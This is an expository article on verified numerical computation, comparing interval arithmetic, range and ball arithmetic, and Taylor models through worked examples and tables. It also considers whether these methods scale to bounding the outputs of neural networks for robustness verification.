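# Taylor models and range arithmetic: what they add to plain interval arithmetic, and whether they scale to deep networks

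## Interval arithmetic and why its bounds are often too wide

Verified computation is a branch of numerical mathematics that produces a lower and an upper bound, with a proof that the answer lies between them. The proof covers every source of error, including computer rounding. An ordinary program instead returns a single number that is usually close to the answer.

The simplest tool for this is interval arithmetic, which computes with pairs of lower and upper bounds instead of single numbers. It takes little computation, but its bounds are often much wider than necessary. Two later methods are meant to fix this. Range arithmetic raises the working precision until rounding error is small enough. Taylor models carry a polynomial plus a small interval for the error, so they preserve information about how a result depends on its inputs. Both methods come from classical numerical analysis, and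 the question of whether they help with neural networks is newer.

### What a verified bound promises

An enclosure of a function on some domain is a set, usually an interval, that is certain to contain every value the function takes there. Testing any number of sample points cannot give that certainty. Rump (2010), in a survey of verification methods, gives the example of Goldbach's conjecture about sums of primes. Trillions of tests had produced no counterexample, but no mathematician considered that a proof.

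Sampling also goes wrong in quite ordinary problems. Rump takes the function

f(x) = sin(2x²/√(cosh x) − x) − arctan(4x + 1) + 1

on [0, 4], where its values run from −0.2959 to 0.5656. A standard minimisation routine in MATLAB, after 18 function evaluations, reported a minimum of −0.0424. It had settled in the wrong valley, and a much stricter tolerance produced the same answer. Interval arithmetic gives [−1.5121, 1.2147] for the same function. That is about three times too wide, but it is true.

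A loose enclosure may be too wide to settle a question, such as whether f is ever below −1, but it never leads to a wrong answer.

### The rules

For intervals [a, b] and [c, d], the basic operations are:

- [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]
- [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]
- [a, b] · [c, d] = [min(ac, ad, bc, bd), max(ac, ad, bc, bd)]

Subtraction gives [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c], because the difference is smallest when the first number is smallest and the second is largest. Multiplication takes the smallest and largest of the four endpoint products, because which products those are depends on the signs. For example, [−1, 2] · [3, 4] = [−4, 8]. Each rule gives exactly the set of possible results, so a single operation doesn't make the bounds wider than necessary.

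Interval arithmetic replaces every number in a formula with an interval and every operation with its interval version. If each input lies in its interval, then every intermediate result and the final result lie in theirs. This is the inclusion guarantee, which the lecture slides *Introduction to Interval Arithmetic* (2025) phrase as the commandment "Thou shalt not lie". Everything else in the method depends on this guarantee.

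A computer stores only finitely many digits, so rounding could break the guarantee. Outward rounding prevents this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. On a machine with three decimal digits, 1/3 becomes [0.333, 0.334], which is slightly wider but still contains the true value. Most modern processors offer both rounding directions, as Kearfott explains in *Interval Computations*, so the method needs no special hardware. *Introduction to Interval Arithmetic* puts the slowdown at around 20-fold in practice, because switching the rounding direction repeatedly interrupts the processor. For large matrix products, Rump reduces the slowdown to about fourfold by storing each interval as a midpoint and a radius.

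Ramon Moore popularized interval arithmetic with a 1962 thesis and a 1966 book. Rump credits Teruo Sunaga with developing it first. Sunaga's master's thesis of February 1956, which was handwritten in Japanese and read by few people, already contained the rules, the outward rounding and the inclusion guarantee.

### A small example

The function x(1 − x) on [0, 1] is zero at both ends and peaks at 0.25 in the middle, so its true range is [0, 0.25]. Interval arithmetic gives

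[0, 1] · (1 − [0, 1]) = [0, 1] · [0, 1] = [0, 1],

which is four times too wide. To reach the upper bound of 1, x would have to be 1 in the first factor and 0 in the second. No single x does that. But the multiplication rule uses only the endpoints of two intervals, and the endpoints carry no record that both intervals came from the same x.

How one writes the formula matters a lot. Multiplied out as x − x², the same function gives [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1], which is worse. Rewritten around the midpoint as 0.25 − (x − 0.5)², it comes out exactly right: x − 0.5 runs over [−0.5, 0.5], its square over [0, 0.25], and the subtraction leaves [0, 0.25]. (The program has to treat squaring as an operation of its own. Multiplying [−0.5, 0.5] by itself as if the two factors were unrelated gives [−0.25, 0.25], and the final answer is then [0, 0.5].)

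If each variable occurs only once in a formula, interval evaluation provably gives the exact range, apart from rounding. Most formulas can't be rewritten this way, and Rump knows of no general recipe for finding the best rearrangement. A version with fewer repetitions can even give a wider result.

The overestimate can be far larger than a factor of four. Rump replaces the outer sine in the function f above with a hyperbolic sine, which grows exponentially. The true range on [0, 4] is then [−0.2962, 6.7189], but interval arithmetic returns an upper bound of about 3.9 × 10¹³. The hyperbolic sine amplifies a modest error in its argument. The argument stays between about −0.13 and 2.67, but interval arithmetic gives [−4, 32] because x occurs in it more than once. The ordinary sine masked this error because its values never exceed 1.

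### Three sources of overestimation

Overestimation is the amount by which an enclosure is wider than the true range. In *Taylor forms*, Neumaier (2002) traces it to dependence, cancellation and wrapping.

Interval arithmetic gives too wide a bound for x(1 − x) because of the dependency problem. When a variable occurs several times, interval arithmetic treats the occurrences as unrelated, which can widen the bounds even in a very short formula.

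Cancellation makes interval bounds too wide relative to the result when a sum or difference is much smaller than the numbers going into it. The widths of the intervals add even when the numbers cancel. If two separate calculations each place π in [3.14, 3.15], interval arithmetic bounds their difference by [−0.01, 0.01], although the true difference is zero.

Wrapping comes from long chains of nested operations on a few variables. If a square is rotated by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it has sides √2 times as long as the square's. Rotating that box by another 45 degrees and enclosing it again gives a box with sides twice as long as the original square's. The excess compounds with each step, which makes wrapping the main obstacle in computing orbits.

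Neumaier counts cancellation and wrapping as special forms of dependence. That seems right, since in all three cases interval arithmetic loses a relation between quantities that the true values satisfy.

The excess width is greatest in long computations. Newton's method for √2 repeats the step x − (x² − 2)/(2x), and with ordinary numbers it reaches 16 correct digits in at most five steps from any starting value between 1 and 2. When Rump applied the same formula to the interval [1.4, 1.5], the interval grew at every step and was [−12.2, 8.5] after the fifth. Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving linear equations, also performs badly with interval operations. On random matrices, it broke down in 96% of trials with 60 unknowns and in every trial with 70.

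Rump blames the wide bounds on misuse of interval arithmetic, and has a point. A version of Newton's method designed for intervals, starting from [1, 2], bounds √2 to 14 digits in four steps. But someone has to rethink each algorithm this way, because running existing code on intervals usually gives bounds that are too wide.

### Splitting the domain

The simplest remedy is to split the domain into pieces, bound the function on each piece and take the union of the bounds. For x(1 − x) on [0, 1], two halves give [0, 0.5] and four quarters give [0, 0.375]. Each further halving of the pieces halves the excess width.

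This works surprisingly well on the hyperbolic sine example. With ten levels of splitting and 159 function evaluations, Rump brings the enclosure down from 3.9 × 10¹³ to [−0.3023, 6.8280], less than 2% wider than the true range. As a shortcut, the scheme takes a piece's exact range from the function's values at its two ends wherever an enclosure of the derivative excludes zero, because the function then only rises or only falls on that piece.

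The drawback of splitting a box is that the number of smaller boxes grows exponentially with the number of variables. Halving every side once gives 2ⁿ boxes in n variables, which is 1,024 for ten variables and over a million for twenty.

### Mean value and centred forms

A subtler remedy changes the formula. Let m be the midpoint of the interval X, and let f′(X) be an interval that contains every value of the derivative on X. Then

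f(X) ⊆ f(m) + f′(X) · (X − m).

The mean value form bounds f over an interval X by f(m) + f′(X)(X − m), where m is a point in X. This bound is valid because, by the mean value theorem, f(x) equals f(m) + f′(ξ)(x − m) for some ξ between m and x, and f′(X) contains every possible f′(ξ). It helps because the first term involves a single point, so dependency does not widen it, and the loose interval f′(X) is multiplied by X − m, which is small when X is narrow.

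For x(1 − x) on [0.2, 0.3], the true range is [0.16, 0.21]. Plain intervals give [0.14, 0.24], which is 0.05 too wide, and the mean value form gives [0.1575, 0.2175], which is 0.01 too wide. On an interval one tenth as wide, [0.245, 0.255], the excess width falls tenfold to 0.005 for plain intervals and a hundredfold to 0.0001 for the mean value form. According to *On the evaluation of rational functions in interval arithmetic* (1981), Moore had seen this pattern in examples and conjectured that it holds in general. Rump credits Eldon Hansen with a proof in 1969.

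The mean value form loses its advantage on wide intervals. For x(1 − x) over the whole of [0, 1], it gives [−0.25, 0.75], which is as wide as the plain interval result, [0, 1]. (Kearfott gets [−0.75, 0.25] for the negated function, x(x − 1).) The plain and mean value enclosures are both valid, so we can intersect them, but the result, [0, 0.75], is still three times as wide as the true range, [0, 0.25].

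The mean value form is one of the centred forms, which expand a function around one point. A sharper centred form uses slopes instead of derivatives, enclosing the quotient (f(x) − f(m))/(x − m) directly. For x(1 − x) with m = 0.5, that quotient is 0.5 − x, which stays in [−0.5, 0.5], and the enclosure of the function becomes [0, 0.5].

Rump compared all three methods on the sine function f given above, over intervals centred at 2. Each entry shows how many times wider the enclosure was than the true range.

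| Radius of the interval | Plain intervals | Mean value form | Slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 5.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 5.86 | 1.21 | 1.03 |
| 0.1 | 5.81 | 3.56 | 1.31 |
| 0.5 | 4.22 | 18.1 | 3.16 |
| 2 | 3.17 | 2041 | 3.17 |

The mean value form gives nearly exact bounds on tiny intervals, but on large ones plain evaluation is tighter by a factor of several hundred. Slopes degrade more gently but don't solve the problem either. On the hyperbolic sine version at radius 2, all three enclosures were more than 10¹¹ times too wide. Neumaier describes centred forms as the degree-1 case of Taylor forms, the wider class that includes Taylor models, so the table suggests that higher-degree forms may also give poor bounds on large intervals.

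### The question for a neural network

A neural network is a function made of layers. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a layer as a function that takes a list of numbers x, computes the weighted sums Ax + b, and applies a fixed activation function to the result. Here A is a table of weights and b is a list of offsets. The most common activation function in verification is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Others, such as tanh and the sigmoid, are smooth S-shaped curves. Each layer's outputs, called neurons, are the inputs to the next layer. Deep learning uses networks with several layers.

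Verifying a network means finding bounds on its outputs that hold at every point in a box of inputs, which is given by an interval for each input. Usually the goal is to prove a particular property, and *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) writes this property as linear inequalities that the outputs must satisfy for all inputs in the box. A typical property is robustness, for example that the network assigns the same digit to a picture of a handwritten digit when every pixel can vary by a small amount. A verifier can prove this by showing that the score of the right digit minus the score of each other digit stays above zero on the whole box.

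Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe how researchers pose the verification question in practice. A tool receives a network, a condition on the inputs, a condition on the outputs and a time limit, and must prove the property or produce a counterexample. A correct answer earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. Ladner and colleagues still call network verification an open problem.

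A tiny network is enough to show where intervals run into trouble. Bollig gives one with a single ReLU layer and a final sum that computes the larger of two numbers:

max(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂).

Suppose both inputs lie in [0, 1] and the property to prove is that the output never exceeds 1.5. The output in fact never exceeds 1, but interval arithmetic gives [0, 1] for the first term, [0, 1] for the second and 0 for the third, so its bound on the output is [0, 2] and the proof fails. This is the dependency problem again, since x₂ occurs three times. Splitting the range of x₂ in half lowers the upper bound to exactly 1.5, which proves the property. Splitting is easy with two inputs, but a 28-by-28-pixel image has 784, and halving the range of each one once would give 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes.

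Rounding causes a separate problem. Ladner and colleagues note that many verification algorithms implicitly assume exact real numbers, while networks run in floating-point arithmetic, where the order of operations can change the result. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives an example in which 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ evaluates to 0 in double precision with rounding downwards. According to *TAO* (2025), proofs over the real numbers can certify networks that fail when run on a computer. Outward rounding accounts for rounding errors in the verifier's own arithmetic, but not automatically for those in a deployed network that adds the same numbers in a different order.

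## Range arithmetic: raising the precision until the error is small enough

Outward rounding ensures that an interval contains the true value, but the interval may still be wide. If a program carries 16 digits and subtracts two numbers that agree in the first 15, only about one digit of the difference is reliable, and the interval is correspondingly wide. Range arithmetic addresses this by automatically carrying more digits when they are needed. The program keeps an error bound with every number, checks whether the bound on the answer is small enough, and starts again with more digits if it isn't.

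Some writers also use the name more loosely, for any computation with the range of values a quantity can take. Gibb, in *Procedures for Range Arithmetic* (1961), used it for ordinary interval arithmetic and traced the term "range number" to a 1951 book by P. S. Dwyer. *Approximate Numbers* uses it the same way, for a package that stores π to four digits as "between 3.141 and 3.142".

The stricter use of the term comes from Oliver Aberth, a mathematician at Texas A&M University, and Mark Schaefer, who published "Precise computation using range arithmetic, via C++" in 1992. Aberth had already described the idea in "A precise numerical analysis program" (1974), which presents software that solved a few standard problems to as many correct decimal places as the user asked for, up to 2,000. The software stored each number as an interval with a multi-precision midpoint and automatically discarded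 digits that were no longer meaningful.

### How the computation runs

Each number is written m ± r, where m is the midpoint and r is the radius, and the true value lies between m − r and m + r. The midpoint can have thousands of digits, but the radius needs only a few because more would barely change the error bound.

Every operation updates both parts:

- (a ± r) + (b ± s) = (a + b) ± (r + s)
- (a ± r) · (b ± s) = ab ± (|a|s + |b|r + rs)

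The program then rounds the new midpoint to the working precision and adds the rounding error to the radius. Subtraction works like addition, and the radii still add. Functions such as sine need their own rules. The slope of sine stays between −1 and 1, so sin(m ± r) lies within r of sin(m).

Suppose we want 22/7 − π to four significant digits, and the program starts with five-digit numbers and a radius of one unit in the last place. It computes

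(3.1429 ± 0.0001) − (3.1416 ± 0.0001) = 0.0013 ± 0.0002.

The radius is 15% of the answer, so even the second digit is in doubt. The program detects this by comparing the radius with the accuracy requested. It can't repair the result, because the missing digits were never computed, so it starts again with 22/7 and π computed to ten digits. The difference is now 0.001264489 ± 0.000000002, which is accurate enough. A program may also have to restart partway through a calculation, for example when it needs to divide by a number whose interval still contains zero.

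Johansson (2016), in *Arb*, recommends doubling the precision at each attempt, and gives the example of sin(π + e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). The answer is roughly −e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which has more than 4,300 zeros after the decimal point, so the program cannot distinguish it from zero until it computes π to more places than that. Starting from 64 bits, the first eight attempts all returned zero plus or minus a small error. The ninth used 16,384 bits, or about 4,900 decimal digits, and returned −1.13548386531474 × 10⁻⁴³⁴³ with an error in the last digit or so. The precisions of the eight failed attempts add up to only 16,320 bits, so if computing time grows at least in proportion to the number of digits, together they took less time than the ninth.

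Using the same precision for every operation wastes work. *Fast Real Evaluation Through Sound Mixed-Precision Tuning* (2024) gives the example of sin(πx) + 2 for x around 10¹⁰⁰. For an answer to 20 decimal places, the product πx needs at least 120 correct digits, because the sine depends on what is left after subtracting multiples of 2π. The sine's output and the final addition need far fewer. Choosing a precision for each operation avoids the wasted work without weakening the guarantee.

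### Rump's expression

The best-known demonstration of why a program should carry error bounds is an expression that Rump constructed in the 1980s:

f = 333.75b⁶ + a²(11a²b² − b⁶ − 121b⁴ − 2) + 5.5b⁸ + a/(2b),

with a = 77617 and b = 33096. On an IBM mainframe of the time, he obtained

- 1.172603 with about 8 digits,
- 1.1726039400531 with about 17 digits,
- 1.172603940053178 with about 34 digits.

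Most people would trust that. The results agree to every digit shown, and comparing runs at different precisions is a common way to check a calculation. But the true value is −0.827396, so even the sign is wrong. (Rump's survey prints −0.827386, a misprint, since it also gives the value as a/(2b) − 2.)

The two inputs satisfy a² = 5.5b² + 1 exactly. Substituting this into the formula makes everything except the last fraction collapse to −2. The computer doesn't know that and has to find the −2 by adding two enormous numbers:

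5.5b⁸ = 7,917,111,340,668,961,361,101,134,701,524,942,848

333.75b⁶ + a²(…) = −7,917,111,340,668,961,361,101,134,701,524,942,850

The two numbers differ only in the last two of their 37 digits, and none of the three precisions keeps that many digits. The rounded numbers happened to cancel to exactly zero each time, leaving a/(2b) = 1.1726… as the answer.

In range arithmetic, the large terms still cancel, but their radii don't. With 17 digits of precision, the last digit kept of a 37-digit number stands for 10²⁰, so the radius of the result is at least about 10²⁰. With 34 digits, it is still in the thousands. Both intervals contain the true value, but they are so wide that the program raises the precision again. At 68 digits, all the large products fit without rounding, the main part is exactly −2, and only the division a/(2b) leaves an error. The program can then print −0.827396059946 and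 dozens more digits, all guaranteed.

The original expression was built for a kind of mainframe arithmetic that few computers use now. Rump also gives a version for modern hardware:

21b² − 2a² + 55b⁴ − 10a²b² + a/(2b).

With the same a and b, it produces the same wrong answer in single, double and extended precision. The largest terms here have 20 digits, and extended precision carries about 19.

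### What more digits cannot decide

A range computation can prove that a number is not zero, even one as small as 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰, because the interval will exclude zero once the precision is high enough. It usually can't prove that a number is exactly zero, because raising the precision only shrinks the interval, say from 0 ± 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 0 ± 10⁻²⁰⁰, and every such interval still contains nonzero values.

*Small-Data Computing* describes how Google's developers rebuilt the Android calculator so that rounding errors never affect a displayed result. To divide by x, the calculator computes digits of x until it finds one that isn't zero. In 1 ÷ (π² ÷ π − π), the divisor is exactly zero, so the calculator never finds one and eventually times out. As a partial remedy, the developers made it keep an exact fraction alongside the digits where possible, which lets it detect 1 ÷ 0 immediately. Later versions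 also recognise rational multiples of π, so they evaluate sin(π/6) as exactly ½.

The same difficulty affects questions that don't involve zero. If the true answer is exactly 2 but the program computes 2 ± ε at every precision, it can't determine whether the decimal expansion should start with 1.999 or 2.000. The calculator therefore guarantees only that the displayed number is off by less than one unit in its last digit. Johansson had to treat cases like log₂(2ⁿ) separately when rounding results correctly to a fixed number of bits, because the precision-raising loop might otherwise never stop.

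Aberth (2007) devotes a chapter of *Introduction to Precise Numerical Methods* to sorting numerical problems into solvable and nonsolvable ones, and the chapters on finding the zeros of functions begin by replacing the original problem with a solvable one. Rump makes a similar distinction for verification methods in general. These methods can prove that a matrix is invertible, but usually not that it is singular, because arbitrarily small changes to a singular matrix can make it invertible.

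If a theorem says that the answer is a whole number, an interval containing only one whole number determines it exactly. Johansson used this to compute p(10²⁰), the number of ways to write 10²⁰ as a sum of positive integers when order doesn't matter. The formula is an infinite series of irrational terms, and the result has more than 11 billion digits, all of them certain. Past versions of the commercial program Maple got p(11269) wrong with the same formula because they evaluated it without a proper error analysis.

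### Ball arithmetic and exact real arithmetic

Today's successor to Aberth's method is usually called ball arithmetic, after the set of points within a given radius of a centre. The main library is Arb, which Johansson wrote in C. It merged into FLINT, a larger number theory library, in 2023. At high precision, Arb needs hardly more computation than ordinary arithmetic with the same number of digits, because it stores the radius with only a few digits. Storing two full-length endpoints would require about twice as much.

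Arb's error bounds are also useful for checking other software. Johansson compared Arb with MPFR, a mature library that the GNU compilers rely on, using random inputs. He found wrong results in MPFR's square root, Bessel functions and Riemann zeta function, which its developers quickly fixed. Two of the three bugs came from error analysis done by hand, which ball arithmetic automates. Ball arithmetic does not protect against mistakes in a program's logic or the mathematics behind it.

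Arb is in active use. *Contact Geometry of the Restricted Three-Body Problem on 𝕊²* (2024) uses its ball arithmetic to establish rigorous inequalities, and needs little more than basic arithmetic and square roots. Schwartz's *BootLoops* (2026) includes Arb in a toolkit for exact calculations in physics and statistics, in which a language model chooses which programs to run and the programs do all the computation.

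In Arb, the user normally writes the loop that raises the precision. Exact real arithmetic systems raise it automatically. In iRRAM, a C++ system by Norbert Müller, the programmer writes code as though real numbers were exact, and the system reruns the program at higher precision whenever an interval is too wide. The Android calculator instead starts from the number of digits it must display and works out how precisely to compute each part. To show π + ⅓ to ten digits, it computes each part to eleven. A student can use it to approximate the derivative of eˣ at 1 by (e¹⁺ʰ − e)/h with h = 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and get e to about a thousand digits, whereas an ordinary calculator returns 0.

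### Rounding error and input width

In all of these examples, the input is a definite number that the program can compute to any precision. Stolfi and Figueiredo point out that the same error bounds can also cover uncertainty from outside the computation, such as measurement errors and manufacturing tolerances. They add that people often use such methods more to bound a function over a range of inputs than to control rounding. Higher precision does not help with bounding a function over a range.

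To see why, take an input with a small radius r and a computation that carries p digits. The radius of the result is then roughly

K · r + C · 10⁻ᵖ,

where K measures how much the formula magnifies the input's radius and C how much rounding error builds up. For an input like π, the radius r is itself a rounding error, so both terms vanish as p grows. The dependency problem is still there, and it makes K larger than it should be, but a large K does no harm when r is 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. If the input is instead a pixel that may vary by 5%, then r is part of the question. More digits shrink the second term and leave the first alone.

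For x(1 − x) on [0, 1], interval arithmetic returns [0, 1], four times as wide as the true range, whether it uses 16 digits or 16,000, because the endpoints are exact in any number system and nothing is rounded. Ball arithmetic does worse here. It writes both factors as 0.5 ± 0.5, and the multiplication rule gives 0.25 ± 0.75, or [−0.5, 1]. The extra term rs in that rule is negligible for narrow balls but not for wide ones.

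Higher precision also would not tighten the bound of [0, 2] on Bollig's small network for computing the larger of two numbers. The true range is [0, 1], and because the network's weights are all 1 or −1, none of the excess comes from rounding. Larger networks do produce rounding errors, but raising the verifier's precision removes only the verifier's own errors, not those of the deployed network.

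Schwartz's toolkit ran into the same limit in a statistical problem. Because of the dependency problem, interval arithmetic gave uselessly wide bounds on a likelihood. Although the toolkit already included Arb, it needed a new routine, ERAS, to handle large products in which the same parameter enters every factor.

Johansson states that Arb is meant for narrow intervals, such as π ± 2⁻³⁰, not for bounding sin([3, 4]). For wide intervals, he suggests high-degree Taylor approximations, which in 2016 Arb supported only in one variable. Taylor models extend that approach to several variables by carrying a polynomial and an error bound through the whole computation.

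## How a Taylor model is built and computed with

A Taylor model keeps the link between a result and its inputs, which interval arithmetic loses, by storing a formula. It represents a function f on a domain D by a polynomial P and an interval I, with the guarantee that

f(x) ∈ P(x − x₀) + I for every x in D.

Here x₀ is a fixed expansion point, usually the middle of D. The polynomial approximates how f depends on x, and the interval, called the remainder, contains the difference between f and the polynomial at every point of D. An ordinary interval encloses the graph of f in a rectangle, whereas a Taylor model encloses it in a band of constant thickness that follows the polynomial's graph.

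With several variables, D is a box and P has mixed terms such as xy. The order of the model is the highest total degree allowed in P, so an order-2 model in x and y has the terms 1, x, y, x², xy and y².

In practice P is close to the Taylor polynomial of f, which has the same value and first n derivatives as f at x₀, but the definition allows any polynomial if I is wide enough. A program can therefore round a coefficient or drop a term, as long as it widens I to cover the error.

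### Sums and products

A program builds the model of a long formula one operation at a time, as in interval arithmetic. It starts from constants and x itself, which are polynomials and so need no remainder. The rules below are those of Kyoko Makino and Martin Berz, who popularised the method from 1996 under the name Taylor models. Neumaier points out that other mathematicians had published similar rules by 1984.

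To add two models, the program adds the polynomials and adds the remainders:

(P₁, I₁) + (P₂, I₂) = (P₁ + P₂, I₁ + I₂).

The coefficients add as ordinary numbers, so 3x and −3x cancel. The remainders add as intervals, whose widths never cancel.

Multiplication takes more work. If r₁ and r₂ are the unknown errors of the two polynomials, the product is

(P₁ + r₁)(P₂ + r₂) = P₁P₂ + P₁r₂ + P₂r₁ + r₁r₂.

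The product of two polynomials of degree n can have degree 2n. The program keeps the terms of P₁P₂ up to degree n as the new polynomial and moves the higher ones, the tail, into the remainder. Writing B(Q) for an interval that contains every value of Q on the domain, the new remainder is

I = B(tail) + B(P₁) · I₂ + B(P₂) · I₁ + I₁ · I₂.

All four terms are small when the domain is narrow. The tail contains only high powers of x − x₀, and when |x − x₀| is at most 0.1, its cube is at most 0.001. The two middle terms are the original remainders, each scaled by the size of the other factor, and the last term is the product of two small intervals.

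### The exponential and other standard functions

To take the exponential of a model, the program splits off the constant term c of the polynomial and treats the rest of the model, g, as a small quantity. Then e^(c + g) = eᶜ · eᵍ, and Taylor's theorem gives

eᵍ = 1 + g + g²/2 + … + gⁿ/n! + e^(θg) · gⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1)!

for some θ between 0 and 1. The program computes the powers of g with the multiplication rule. It doesn't know θ, so it bounds the last term with intervals and adds the result to the remainder.

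The program computes reciprocals, logarithms, square roots and sines the same way, using a different series for each. It must first check that the function is defined on the whole range. For a reciprocal, the enclosure of the denominator must exclude zero.

When the argument is just x, the program can often bound the last term more tightly. If the next derivative keeps the same sign over the domain, the error of the Taylor polynomial takes its extreme values at the ends of the domain or at x₀, so the program can bound the error by evaluating it at those points. *Certified, Efficient and Sharp Univariate Taylor Models in COQ* (Martin-Dorel, Mayero and colleagues, 2013) uses this shortcut for basic functions. For eˣ on [−0.1, 0.1] at order 2, it reduces the remainder from ±0.000184 to [−0.000163, 0.000171].

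### The function eˣ(1 − x) worked in full

Take f(x) = eˣ(1 − x) on [−0.1, 0.1], with x₀ = 0 and order 2. For the exponential, the last term of the series is at most e^0.1 · 0.001/6 = 0.000184 in size, so the two factors are

- eˣ: polynomial 1 + x + x²/2, remainder ±0.000184
- 1 − x: polynomial 1 − x, remainder 0.

Multiplying the polynomials gives

(1 + x + x²/2)(1 − x) = 1 + (x − x) + (x²/2 − x²) − x³/2 = 1 − x²/2 − x³/2.

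The linear terms cancel here because the exponential rises by about as much as 1 − x falls, and this cancellation accounts for most of the gain over interval arithmetic. Interval arithmetic treats the two factors as independent, so their variations of about ±0.1 each add up to about ±0.2.

The term −x³/2 is above order 2, so it goes into the remainder, where it contributes ±0.0005. The remainder of eˣ is multiplied by 1 − x, which is at most 1.1, and contributes ±0.000203. The other two remainder terms are zero because 1 − x has no remainder. The product is 1 − x²/2 with a remainder of about ±0.00070. Since x² lies in [0, 0.01], the polynomial lies in [0.995, 1], and the enclosure of f is about [0.9943, 1.0007].

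The true range is about [0.9947, 1], because f peaks at x = 0 and is lowest at x = 0.1. The table compares several enclosures with this range. For the mean value form, we differentiate f with the product rule and leave the result unsimplified, as a program would.

| Method | Enclosure (rounded) | Width ÷ true width |
|---|---|---|
| Plain intervals | [0.814, 1.216] | 75 |
| Mean value form | [0.969, 1.031] | 12 |
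| Taylor model, order 1 | [0.9900, 1.0061] | 3.0 |
| Taylor model, order 2 | [0.9943, 1.0007] | 1.20 |
| Taylor model, order 3 | [0.9947, 1.0003] | 1.06 |

Terms cancel only inside the polynomial. At order 2, the error of eˣ is roughly x³/6 and the dropped term is −x³/2, so their sum is about −x³/3, which is at most about 0.00035 in size. The remainder is twice as wide as that because the arithmetic adds the two bounds as if the terms were unrelated. The dependency problem therefore remains, but it affects only terms that are already small. Neumaier similarly describes how contributions to the same power of x merge into a single number, while the remaining dependence moves into the high-order remainder.

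Applying Taylor's theorem directly to the whole formula for f, whose third derivative is −(2 + x)eˣ, gives a remainder of ±0.00039, which is smaller than the step-by-step rules give. But the higher derivatives of longer formulas have many terms, most of which contain x. Martin-Dorel and colleagues cite e^(1/cos x) as an example where the direct approach produces very loose bounds, and instead build its model from those of cosine, reciprocal and exponential.

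The result can be the input to another operation. To enclose e^f, the program splits off the constant 1, which leaves g = −x²/2 with a remainder of ±0.00070. g² has no terms up to order 2, so it adds only about 0.00002 to the remainder. Multiplying by e then gives the model of e^f, which is 2.718 − 1.359x² with a remainder of about ±0.0020.

### Integration and differential equations

Integrating a polynomial raises every power by one, so to stay within order n, the rule integrates the terms below degree n exactly and moves the terms of degree n into the remainder. It then multiplies the remainder by x − x₀, because an error of at most r over a distance d changes the integral by at most rd.

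Integrating the model 1 − x²/2 ± 0.00070 from 0 to x gives the polynomial x with a remainder of about ±0.00057. If the program can use terms of degree 3, it keeps −x³/6 and the remainder shrinks to ±0.00007.

Taylor models have no matching rule for derivatives. A function can stay inside a thin band and still oscillate steeply, so a small remainder gives no information about the slope of the error. *A constructive computer-assisted existence proof for a Calabi–Yau metric* (Douglas, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using complex variables. If a complex-differentiable function stays below ε on a disc, its derivative stays below ε/d at points at least d from the edge. The paper therefore computes each model on a slightly larger domain than it needs, so that the derivative is still bounded on the domain it does need.

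Integration also makes it possible to enclose the solutions of differential equations, which give the rate of change of a state. Qian and Platzer (2026), in *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability*, work through the equation x′ = x² for a starting value z anywhere in [1, 1.25] and a time t of at most 1/8. A solution has to satisfy

x(t) = z + ∫₀ᵗ x(s)² ds.

The guessed model has the polynomial z + z²t and the remainder [−1/8, 1/8]. Squaring this model and integrating gives the same polynomial with the remainder [−3/64, 21/256], or about [−0.047, 0.082]. The new remainder fits inside the guessed one, so a fixed-point theorem guarantees that the guessed model contains the true solution for every starting value. If the new remainder had not fitted, the program would have tried a wider guess or a shorter time step.

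### Turning the polynomial into an interval

Range bounding is the separate last step that turns a Taylor model into a lower and an upper bound. It finds an interval containing every value of the polynomial, then adds the remainder. This step can produce loose bounds even when the model is accurate. In the order-3 version of the example, the polynomial is 1 − x²/2 − x³/3 and the remainder is only about 0.00002 wide. Nearly all the excess width in the table comes from range bounding.

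Direct interval evaluation is the bounder that needs the least computation. It bounds x² by [0, 0.01] and x³ by [−0.001, 0.001] separately, so its upper bound is 1.00033, although the polynomial never exceeds 1. The bound again depends on how the polynomial is written. The form 1 − x²(1/2 + x/3) gives the exact range [0.99467, 1]. Many programs use Horner's form, 1 + x · (x · (−1/2 − x/3)), because it needs few multiplications. Interval evaluation of this form treats the two outer factors x as unrelated and gives an upper bound of 1.0053.

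Makino's linear dominated bounder tightens the bounds on a polynomial whose linear terms are the largest. For example, x + x²/4 has a true range of [−0.75, 1.25] on [−1, 1], but direct evaluation gives a lower bound of −1. The linear part is smallest at x = −1, and the quadratic part varies by only 0.25, so the whole polynomial must reach its minimum within 0.25 of x = −1. The bounder discards the rest of the domain and rewrites the polynomial around the midpoint of [−1, −0.75]. This improves the lower bound to −0.754, and a second pass brings it within 0.00001 of the true value.

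This bounder fails when quadratic terms add up across many variables. Neumaier gives the example −x₁² − … − xₙ² on a box where every variable runs from 0.1h to 1.1h. With more than two variables, the method can't discard any part of the box, however small h is.

Another option is to compute the exact range of the quadratic part and use intervals only for the higher-order terms. At the minimum of a quadratic polynomial on a box, each variable is at its lower bound, at its upper bound or between them. With n variables there are 3ⁿ combinations, each with its own system of linear equations to solve. Ten variables give 59,049 combinations and twenty give about 3.5 billion, though a program can often rule out most of them early.

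Bernstein bounders work for any degree. They rewrite the polynomial on [0, 1] as a sum of terms

bₖ · C(n, k) · tᵏ(1 − t)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n, k) is a binomial coefficient. Without the bₖ, the terms are never negative and always add up to 1. The polynomial's value is therefore a weighted average of the numbers bₖ, so it lies between the smallest and the largest of them. For t − t², the running example from interval arithmetic, the three coefficients are 0, 1/2 and 0, and the enclosure is [0, 0.5]. LeanCert, a library for the proof assistant Lean, uses the same polynomial to compare Bernstein bounds with a crude bound that adds up the sizes of all the terms and gives [−2, 2]. Splitting the domain in half and converting again gives the exact range, [0, 0.25].

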